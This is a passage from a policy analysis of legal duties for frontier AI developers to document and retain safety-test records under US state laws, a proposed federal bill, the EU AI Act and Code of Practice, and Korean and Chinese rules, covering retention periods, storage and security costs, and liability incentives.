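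New York's new office might also narrow the gap. It can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples of these, such as having developers send the office their frameworks, don't include test records. If the office tried to restore the replication standard by rule, developers would surely object that the legislature had just repealed it. A requirement to publish more about each test seems easier to defend, and developers would probably then keep better records to support what they published.

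### How far Illinois's audits close the gap

A draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature deleted the requirement before passing the bill (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Illinois is therefore the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

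A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs relevant technical experience, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor has to check whether it did. The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. A developer that had kept only the 33% figure would have trouble proving that it ran the test, let alone that it ran it as promised. The auditor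 would have to describe any material deviation in a report that the developer must publish, with redactions, within 30 days.

This should make large developers keep most of their test records until the next audit, even though the Illinois law has no clause on test records. For a model released just after an audit, that means keeping them for about a year, a substantial improvement on being free to delete them the day after release.

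The effect fades after the audit. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, but the act doesn't require it to keep the evidence that the auditor examined. The auditor may not have a copy either, because the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. If a model caused a disaster three years after its release, investigators could read the auditor's opinion of the company's compliance and a description of the kind of information behind it, but they might not have access to any test transcripts.

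The audit is also only as demanding as the framework. If the framework promises a hacking test but doesn't mention recording the token limit or the discarded runs, an auditor could find that the developer complied even though no outsider could repeat the test. The auditor's report has to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, not whether its test results were correct. A good auditor might check the results anyway and criticise weak records when assessing the company's internal controls. How often this happens will depend on the auditing standards that develop, since the act refers only to generally accepted standards and best practices.

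Illinois officials will see less than the auditor does. They receive the redacted report, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the whole report. But the Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests, so the legislature may have expected officials to obtain some in other ways, such as during an investigation.

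### The federal proposal

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put audits into federal law and override much of what the states have done. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan listed no further action as of September 9.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that includes risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). On this point, it would require more of smaller frontier developers than the state laws do. "Large" developers, those that over the previous 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would also need a public framework and an annual independent audit of whether they followed it.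 So a heavily funded startup with modest sales could need an audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois's law.

The strongest access to records is in the federal bill's rules for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether they were managing catastrophic risks well enough. The verifiers could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. A developer audited once a year can plan which files to delete after the audit, but this is harder when a verifier may ask for a file on any day. The bill would therefore probably make these companies keep detailed records for longer than Illinois's law does.

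That would again be an indirect effect. The sponsors' summary mentions neither a retention period for test records nor a replication standard, although a summary can omit such details. The bill would leave some specifics to Commerce, which would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The subjects listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) include how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities and how it ensures that it follows its framework. Commerce could plausibly require developers to describe their record-keeping under either subject.

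The federal fines would be much larger than the states'. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. Under current state laws, the maximum for a single violation is $1 million in California and $3 million in New York and Illinois.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Its sponsors cite the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what they are targeting. The bill would probably also stop a state from bringing back the replication clause, since a duty to document safety tests for outsiders closely resembles a transparency obligation. Developers would then follow one set of rules instead of three, but any general duty to keep the underlying test data would have to come from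 a federal law or regulation.

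## What test records do the EU and other jurisdictions require?

The European Union requires developers to document their tests in much more detail than any US state does. The binding AI Act sets out in general terms what a developer must record. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. South Korea and China also regulate advanced AI, but their rules require less information about tests of dangerous capabilities.

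### The binding duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, which are products built on models. The rules for models cover any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. They took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before then into compliance, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

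Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this documentation includes the testing process and evaluation results. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, the EU's category for the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, and conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming.

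*Annex XI* to the act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes the text in its online edition of the act and the Code. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must describe in detail how it evaluated the model and what the results were, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe how it organised adversarial testing.

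For the hacking test with 1,000 attempts and a 33% success rate, the developer would have to write down the 33%, what it measures and how the developer judged it. But the annex doesn't mention transcripts, token limits or discarded runs, and a developer could plausibly call its description "detailed" without them.

Article 53 of the act sets no retention period for the documentation. Article 54 sets one, but only for developers based outside the EU, which must appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the article. The act itself therefore requires a ten-year record of an American or Chinese developer's model, but not of a model from Mistral, which is based in Paris. Mistral must still have its documentation ready when officials ask,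 so the difference matters mainly after a model has left the market.

### Signing the Code, or not

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published the final Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and its lead drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 developers.

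Developers can sign individual chapters of the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains nearly all the duties to record safety tests, so xAI took on almost the same commitments on test records as the companies that signed the whole Code.

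Signing the Code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes in its recitals that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. But developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission and a board of EU member states endorsed this one in August 2025. Latham & Watkins add that the AI Office will consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

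A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show the AI Office by other means how its measures meet the act's requirements. Latham & Watkins expects that the AI Office may look for standards comparable to the Code's, although insisting on the Code itself would undermine its voluntary status. Meta can therefore avoid specifics such as the number of sample transcripts, but it still has to document its tests, design its own format and persuade officials that the format is good enough. Meta has enough lawyers to do this, but for an entrant, following the Code is probably cheaper than inventing an alternative.

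### What the Model Report contains

Before a signatory puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report on the model, its risks and its tests. The contents are in Commitment 7 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Measure 7.3 deals with tests and requires the following, among other things:

- all results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
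- the tasks, and how the developer ran and scored them
- how the testers elicited the model's full ability, for example with better tools, prompts or scaffolding
- how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that the testers had

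The words "all results" include tests that a developer chose not to rely on, which SB 1047 did not cover. A signatory has to report every hacking test relevant to the risk, even if it would prefer to rely only on the one with the lowest score.

The item on elicitation is also more demanding than it looks, because signatories promise elsewhere in the Code to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If the relevant attacker is a criminal group with good software, a test with a bare prompt and a small token budget would be inadequate, and the Model Report has to contain enough detail for an official to notice. The information on resources also helps officials judge this, because it includes how long the testers had. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

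Five samples can show an official what the tasks look like, but they do little to verify the score. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 hacking runs, the model captured the flag by reading a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake. Five random transcripts would include at least one of these runs only about 10% of the time. With 100 transcripts, the chance would be about 88%. The Code partly allows for this by requiring the developer to send "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks for them. The developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but this only helps if the developer has noticed the transcript.

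The right to more samples is the closest the Code comes to requiring developers to keep their transcripts, because a company that kept only the first five from each test could not answer a request for more. The Code sets no time limit on these requests, so it's unclear how long after release a developer must be able to answer one.

In other parts of the Model Report, the developer must describe the versions of the model it will put on the market and how their risks and protections differ. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for errors such as tests that underestimated the model. It must also describe how it decided to release the model, whether outside evaluators influenced that decision, and what foreseeable conditions would make the justification fail. Together, these cover most of what a reader needs to interpret a test score.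 The Code doesn't explicitly mention discarded runs, but it requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results, which should include 100 runs that ended because the network crashed.

### A replication standard of sorts

The Code also includes a requirement close to the replication standard that New York repealed and Newsom vetoed in California. Signatories promise that the tests in their full risk assessments will be reproducible. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check or improve on them.

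This requirement goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, because the results must be reproducible, not only the procedure. If the success rate were 33% in the first set of runs and 60% in the second, that would suggest a flaw in the test or its description.

The requirement is weaker in another respect, because a developer can choose how to show that a test is reproducible. The Code's examples, none of them compulsory, include peer review, a successful repeat by an independent party, and securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. The requirement also does not cover the quicker, often automated tests that signatories run at intervals during a model's development.

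### Who reads the report, and how often it changes

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and can't redact it unless a national security law requires it. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Officials in California, New York and Illinois receive much less information.

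However, the public may see less in Europe than in the United States. Signatories have to publish a summarised Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments whether or not publication would reduce the risk.

After releasing a model, the developer must update its Model Report if something seriously undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, for example if the developer gives the model new tools or if better tests appear. It must send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Small and medium-sized firms may include less detail in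 their reports, to the extent their limited capacity makes this necessary.

The Code lets a developer avoid some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model, a shortcut that is easier for incumbents to use than for entrants. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, and it must not introduce any materially different way for harm to happen. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators, and can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk. The developer still has to justify the comparison in a Model Report.

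The developer must know the reference model well. The Code assumes that developers know their own models this well, but to use someone else's, a developer needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the weights. A company releasing a smaller version of its flagship can easily compare the two, while an entrant has no flagship and its rivals are unlikely to share this information about theirs. The incumbent's advantage is limited, because a model that advances the state of the art can't qualify, whoever made it. But it could still save an incumbent a fair amount of work on the cheaper models it releases alongside its best one.

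### Records for later requests

Signatories must also keep documents that they don't routinely send to anyone. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of the evaluations conducted under the chapter, including their results and strategies, and descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety mitigations and the systems that use it. Signatories must keep these records for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market and give them to the AI Office on request. Because the measure covers every evaluation under the chapter, it seems to include the quick tests during development that don't have to be reproducible.

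The measure also adds a looser duty to keep track of key decisions in the risk assessment and the reasons for choosing any method the developer relies on to comply. Developers needn't collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, since a company can leave the reasoning in emails and meeting notes until then. But those notes may be hard to find after several years, and the people who wrote them may have left. The ten-year period appears before this duty in the text, so it isn't clear that it applies to the notes.

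| Record under the Code | Who can see it | How long the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The AI Office, normally by release | No stated period |
| Detailed description of evaluations | The AI Office, on request | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Key decisions and reasons for methods | The AI Office, on request | No clear period |
| Information about serious incidents | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | At least five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later |
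| General documentation of the model | The AI Office, on request; companies building on the model see part of it | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |

The five-year rule for incidents, in Measure 9.4, covers information including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and a root cause analysis with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A developer can't write such an analysis from a score alone. According to the Code's recitals, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies have to start tracking it beforehand. Anthropic's search of its old test runs, for example, depended on transcripts the company had kept.

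The last row of the table comes from the Transparency chapter, which applies to general-purpose models more widely. Developers can comply by filling in a Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form's categories include licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data, and energy use. Safety tests don't have their own category, but Measure 10.1 of the Code covers them for systemic-risk models.

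However, the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* has useful rules on how to keep records. A developer that updates its documentation must keep the earlier versions, check the documents for quality and protect them from unintended changes. An investigator can then see both what the developer had written at release and what it wrote after something went wrong.

### What the AI Office can demand

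The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves. *Lawfare*, a legal publication, describes three powers of increasing force in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The first power is to request documents. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask for the documentation the developer drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The additional information matters most for test records. If a Model Report gives a hacking score that looks too low, the Commission could ask for all 1,000 transcripts, provided it needs them to assess compliance. It could ask the same of a company that never signed the Code.

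The second power is to test the model. *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. This gives developers a practical reason to keep good records, because a company that can't produce its transcripts may have to let officials run the test again. The new test would not show what the developer knew when it released the model.

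The third is to request measures, which range from steps to bring the developer into compliance to recalling a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In New York, by comparison, the maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For a startup with €100 million, that is 15% of turnover. The Commission would presumably fine a small company much less for poor paperwork, but a cautious investor might still ask about the risk. *Lawfare* notes that failing to answer a request for documents, or giving incomplete or misleading answers, can itself lead to a fine.

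None of this stops a developer from deleting a file before anyone asks for it. A new Article 75a in the 2026 amendments could prevent that for AI systems, but not for models as such. It lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. It applies to most systems that a company, or another firm in the same group, builds on its own general-purpose model, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

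A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model is probably such a system. An order about the chatbot might cover some tests of the underlying model, if they bear on the chatbot's compliance. The article would not cover a company that only supplies a model for others to build on. An order also could not recover anything a company had already deleted.

### The separate regime for high-risk systems

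The AI Act's best-known record-keeping rules apply to a different category, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device, regardless of how much computing went into its model. Under Article 18, the company that provides the system must keep certain records for 10 years after the system goes on the market, including its technical documentation, documents on quality management, and the declaration that it conforms to the act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* has the full list.

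These rules are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments moved the starting date to December 2, 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Older guidance, including a European Commission Q&A, gives the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

The act's rules on raw test records are stricter for high-risk systems than for frontier models. Annex IV, which sets the contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation, includes test logs and signed, dated test reports. Annex XI has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The maker of a recruitment tool will therefore have to keep its test logs for 10 years, while the developer of a model that can break into computer networks has an express duty to keep only a description of its tests. Smaller firms may give the Annex IV information in a simplified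 form.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, makes a similar distinction. It applies risk-management duties to operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the US state laws. These operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't prescribe particular tests or require operators to keep the underlying data.

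The act expressly requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes certain uses in health care, hiring and lending, to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. The decree that implements the act sets the period at five years. A frontier model used only as a general chatbot could fall outside this duty. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

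China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical document, the basis for a later national standard, sets out the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

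Most of these questions are about what a model may say, on topics ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and commercial secrets. They would reveal little about whether the model can break into a network. Developers submit the assessment and the test questions when they register a service, so the authorities have a copy of the main documents even if the company loses its own. The Interim Measures set no retention period for the test results behind the assessment. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but those logs record how a network operates, not how a model performed in a test.

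## How long must test records be kept, and what risks come with keeping them?

The main retention periods for model test records range from five to ten years, and some last until five years after the model is no longer in use. Storing the files costs very little, but protecting them and keeping old tests in working order costs more. Someone may also use the records against the developer in court.

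### Three ways to start the clock

A retention period can start on the date of a document, on the date of the model's release, or at the end of its deployment. Suppose a large developer releases a model on March 1, 2027, and publishes a partly redacted summary of its tests the same day. In June 2029, the model contributes to a serious incident, which the developer writes up in August. The developer withdraws the model on March 1, 2030.

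| Record | Retention period | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Information redacted from the summary (California, New York, Illinois) | Five years, presumably from publication | March 2032 |
| Information about the incident (EU Code of Practice) | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | August 2034 |
| Unredacted audit report (Illinois) | Deployment plus five years | March 2035 |
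| Detailed description of the evaluations (EU Code of Practice) | At least ten years from release on the EU market | March 2037 |

The replication clauses that Newsom vetoed and New York repealed would have made the developer keep the test records themselves until March 2035.

California's law doesn't specify when its five-year period begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) doesn't give a starting date for New York's period either. The natural starting date is publication, since nothing has been redacted before then.

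A period that starts on the document's date is easy to apply, but it can end while people are still using the model. If the developer kept this model on the market until 2034, it could delete the redacted information two years before withdrawing the model. The EU rule on incidents avoids part of this problem. If the developer learned in 2033 that its model had contributed to an attack in 2029, and wrote up the incident then, it would have to keep that document until 2038.

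Counting from release gives the developer a single deletion date, known from the first day. The drawback is that later documents don't have to be kept as long. Under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that updates a model's general documentation must keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release. If the model was released in March 2027, the developer could delete a version replaced in February 2037 after only a month. This might happen when a developer keeps updating one model instead of releasing new ones.

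Counting the retention period from the end of deployment keeps the records available for as long as the model is on offer, but the developer can't schedule their deletion in advance. The records are kept for less time than the EU's ten years if the model is deployed for less than five years, and longer if it is deployed for more. Developers often replace models within a few years, so the EU period will usually be longer.

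The Illinois retention period is also ambiguous because the annual audit covers the developer's compliance and may involve several models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the period as the time "the model" is deployed plus five years, while DLA Piper refers to the time that developers deploy "a frontier model". If a report covers three models, a cautious developer would count from the withdrawal of the last one. Read literally, DLA Piper's wording would mean that a company that always has some frontier model on the market could never delete any of its audit reports. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and keeping a few reports forever would cost almost nothing, but the same ambiguity would be a bigger problem in a law about transcripts.

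### When does the deployment of an open-weight model end?

Suppose the developer had let anyone download the model's weights in 2027. In March 2030 it removes the download and closes its own service. Thousands of people still have copies, and other companies still sell access to the model.

If "deployment" means the developer's own activity, it ended in March 2030, and the developer can delete the audit report in March 2035. DLA Piper's summary supports this reading, because it bases the period on how long developers "deploy" a model. California's law has no such retention period, but it similarly defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Levi and colleagues, however, describe the Illinois period as "the life of the model plus five years". A model that people can copy freely may have no end of life, so on that reading the developer might have to keep the report forever.

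If the developer left the download up for three years, it was making the model available the whole time. The least plausible reading then seems to be that it deployed the model only once, on the day it published the weights, so that the five years ended in March 2032.

It is more sensible to judge when deployment ends by the developer's own conduct, because the developer can't recall the copies or find out when the last one stops running. But the records may still be useful after 2035 if people are still using the model. Counting the retention period from release avoids having to decide when deployment ends. Under the EU's ten-year rule, the period would end in March 2037 whether or not the weights are public. A legislature that wanted to keep the deployment rule could define the end of deployment as the day the developer stops offering the model, and set a minimum of ten years from release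 for models with public weights.

### What should determine the length?

Harm from a model can take years to appear. A model that gives a criminal useful advice in 2029 may contribute to an attack in 2031, and victims might need another year or two to work out that a model was involved. By then, the developer may have deleted the information it redacted from its summary.

Victims generally have two years to sue for personal injury in California and three in New York, although this period sometimes starts only when they discover the injury. Someone hurt in New York in June 2031 could normally sue until June 2034. The redacted information might be gone by then, but a record kept throughout deployment and for five years afterward would still exist.

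The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives victims longer to sue. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. For the example model, the ten-year limit falls in March 2037, the same month the Code's ten-year period ends. Keeping the records somewhat longer would be safer, because a victim who sues in the last week may need them for years afterwards.

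Records also let people compare successive models. To find out whether hacking ability rose steadily between 2027 and 2032 or jumped with one model, a researcher needs comparable tests from each year. Scores and settings take up very little space, so a developer could keep them indefinitely. But if someone invents a much better test in 2032, the developer will need the 2027 model itself, because the old transcripts won't show how it would have done on the new test.

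Different files need to be kept for different periods. Ten years from release seems reasonable for transcripts and settings. Keeping the weights is riskier, and there is less reason to keep them once nobody uses the model and newer models can do everything it could.

### How long other industries keep records

Drug companies, makers of medical devices and financial auditors all have retention duties, but the periods vary widely.

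| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US drug trials (21 CFR 312.57 and 312.62) | Two years after the drug's approval; if there is no approval, generally two years after the company ends the investigation and notifies the regulator |
| EU drug trials (Regulation 536/2014, Article 58) | 25 years after the end of the trial |
| US medical devices (21 CFR Part 820, which incorporates the standard ISO 13485) | The lifetime of the device, and at least two years from its release |
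| EU medical devices (Regulation 2017/745, Article 10) | Ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants |
| US financial audits (17 CFR 210.2-06) | Seven years after the auditor concludes the audit or review |

If regulators applied these periods to the example model, the developer would have to keep its records until very different dates. If each new customer counts as a new device, the EU device rule would require the developer to keep its documentation until 2040, because it offered the model until 2030. The EU trial rule would require it to keep records of tests that ended in early 2027 until 2052. The US trial rule could not be applied directly, because no regulator approves a frontier model before its release.

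Expected harm explains some of the differences in retention periods. An implant can fail after many years in the body, so it makes sense to keep its records longer. But differences between drugs can't explain why drug trial records must be kept for two years on one continent and 25 on the other, because the drugs are often the same. Legislators considering a period for AI tests therefore shouldn't treat any one industry's number as scientifically correct.

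The audit rule requires auditors to keep relevant documents that contain their conclusions, opinions or analyses, including information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with their final conclusions. This requirement matters more than the length of the retention period. None of the three US state laws on frontier models has such a requirement for test results.

### Storage is cheap

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 tests of a model, each producing a million tokens of text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the transcripts come to 200 GB. At $0.02 per GB a month, ten years of storage costs 200 × 0.02 × 120 = $480.

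The weights take up more space than the transcripts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, which would cost about $4,800 to store over the same period. The price used here is close to Amazon's 2025 list price for standard cloud storage, $0.023 per GB a month, at which the transcripts would cost $552 and the weights $5,520. Amazon's cheapest archive service cost about $0.001 per GB a month, or $24 for the transcripts and $240 for the weights. That service takes hours to return a file, but the delay hardly matters for an audit.

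Careless logging can increase these costs considerably. An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, and some software may save the whole text every time. If each run has 100 steps of equal length, the transcripts become about 50 times larger, reaching 10 TB, and storing them costs about $24,000. Copies of 100 simulated networks, at 50 GB each, would take another 5 TB and cost $12,000. Even with two backup copies of everything, the total would be around $120,000 over ten years, a tiny amount compared with the cost of training such a model.

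### Security and old software

Protecting the files is harder, because a developer that keeps hazardous transcripts or the weights of a model without safeguards for ten years has to guard them from theft throughout that time.

Signatories of the EU AI Office's Code promise to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A developer that deletes a withdrawn model's weights therefore has no further security duty for that model, but one that keeps them to repeat old tests must continue to protect them. The Code exempts a model from this duty if it is less capable than a model whose weights are public, and an old frontier model may well qualify after a few years. Its test records can still be sensitive at that point, because a recorded attack might work on a newer model or an old computer network.

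Keeping a test runnable takes regular work. The 2027 hacking test depends on particular versions of an operating system, code libraries and chip drivers, and by 2035 the chips may be hard to find. The developer can save the software as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with everything installed), but someone still has to check periodically that it starts. The old software will also have known security holes, so the developer should run it on an isolated network.

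Suppose an engineer who costs the company $300,000 a year spends two weeks a year on this. That comes to about $115,000 over ten years, more than 20 times the $5,280 for storing the basic transcripts and the weights. The $300,000 and the two weeks are guesses, but the engineer's time would cost more than the storage even if the work took only one day a year.

A developer can avoid most of this work if the law requires only that an auditor be able to read the record, since plain text files from 2027 will almost certainly still open in 2037. Keeping tests repeatable for ten years takes much more work, and a legislature that wants this should decide whether the extra checks are worth the cost.

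### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires. This limit can conflict with a duty to keep test records if the records contain personal data. The transcript of a hacking test on a simulated network may contain none, but a model that got out onto the real internet could copy a company's customer list into it. Tests based on real users' conversations raise the problem more often.

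The GDPR allows organisations to refuse a request to delete data that they need to comply with a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a New York or Illinois retention duty doesn't justify keeping a European user's conversation on this ground, although the developer may have another lawful basis. The EU AI Office's Code is voluntary, so a developer would do better to cite the AI Act itself. The Code's five-year rule for incident records is also subject to other EU law.

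Developers can usually avoid the conflict by removing names and other identifying details when they store the transcript. If an investigator may need the originals, the developer can store them separately and record why they are being kept and when they will be deleted. If the personal details affect the test, the developer could use invented people from the start.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

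A record that helps a regulator can also help someone who is suing the developer. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, the company releases it anyway, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could use the test transcript as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A developer that expects this has a reason to skip the test or to record as little of it as possible.

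In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study a closely related problem. They model companies that can pay to find out how much harm their products will do. Customers subtract the expected harm from what they are willing to pay, so bad news reduces profits.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company would earn $25 million if customers knew it was safe, $1 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $9 million if they knew that nobody had tested it and assumed an average risk. (These figures come from a straight-line demand curve, with a profit of (10 − h)²/4 when the expected harm h is 0, 8 or 4.)

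If the company must disclose what it finds, a test gives it an even chance of earning $25 million or $1 million, for an average of $13 million. That is $4 million more than it would earn without a test, so it will pay up to $4 million for one.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company can hide a bad result, and customers can't tell whether a silent company has tested its product. Suppose half of all companies run a test. Then a third of the silent ones are hiding bad results, which makes customers warier of silence, and a silent company earns about $5.4 million. A company that tests has an even chance of earning $25 million or $5.4 million, for an average of $15.2 million. That is $9.8 million more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay up to that much for the test.

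A company would therefore run a $6 million test under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure. Yet Polinsky and Shavell show that, with this kind of demand curve, a test whose result becomes public is worth twice as much to society as to the company, or $8 million here, so mandatory disclosure would prevent a worthwhile test. Under voluntary disclosure, however, people buy dangerous products from companies that stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better overall, but they found no simple condition for telling which.

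Polinsky and Shavell's model fits frontier AI only in part. It assumes that a product harms the customers who buy it, but an AI-assisted cyberattack may harm people who never used the AI. Customers might not pay less for an AI system that is dangerous to other people, so bad test results would hurt the developer less through lost sales and more through lawsuits and regulation. The model is also about disclosure, and a developer can keep records without publishing them. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a company has information about a risk. Good records make this much easier, so a duty to keep them can discourage testing even if the public never sees them.

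### Lawsuits change the incentive

The effect of lawsuits depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared strict liability and negligence. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. Under strict liability, a company that must pay $100 million for an accident whether or not it knew of the risk gains nothing from ignorance, and a test may help it prevent the accident. Under negligence, a company can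 benefit from ignorance if courts judge its care only by the risks it knew about, but not if they also consider what it should have found out.

Strict liability works less well in practice. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make the value of information negative for a company, because one that stays uninformed can insure itself against turning out to be a bad risk. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak when the damage would exceed the company's worth. A developer worth $1 billion can't pay for a $50 billion disaster, so it has too little financial reason to find out whether its model could cause one.

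Liability and the risk of leaks can also affect how much a company tests. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies strict liability for harm that nobody could have known about until some customers had suffered it. A seller may then test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a bad product before the public notices, or test too little because a whistleblower might reveal a bad result. In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar finds that product liability law can also discourage manufacturers from learning about the risks of products already in use. For an AI developer, this would mean fewer tests after release, when it learns how people use the model.

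### Does mandatory testing solve the problem?

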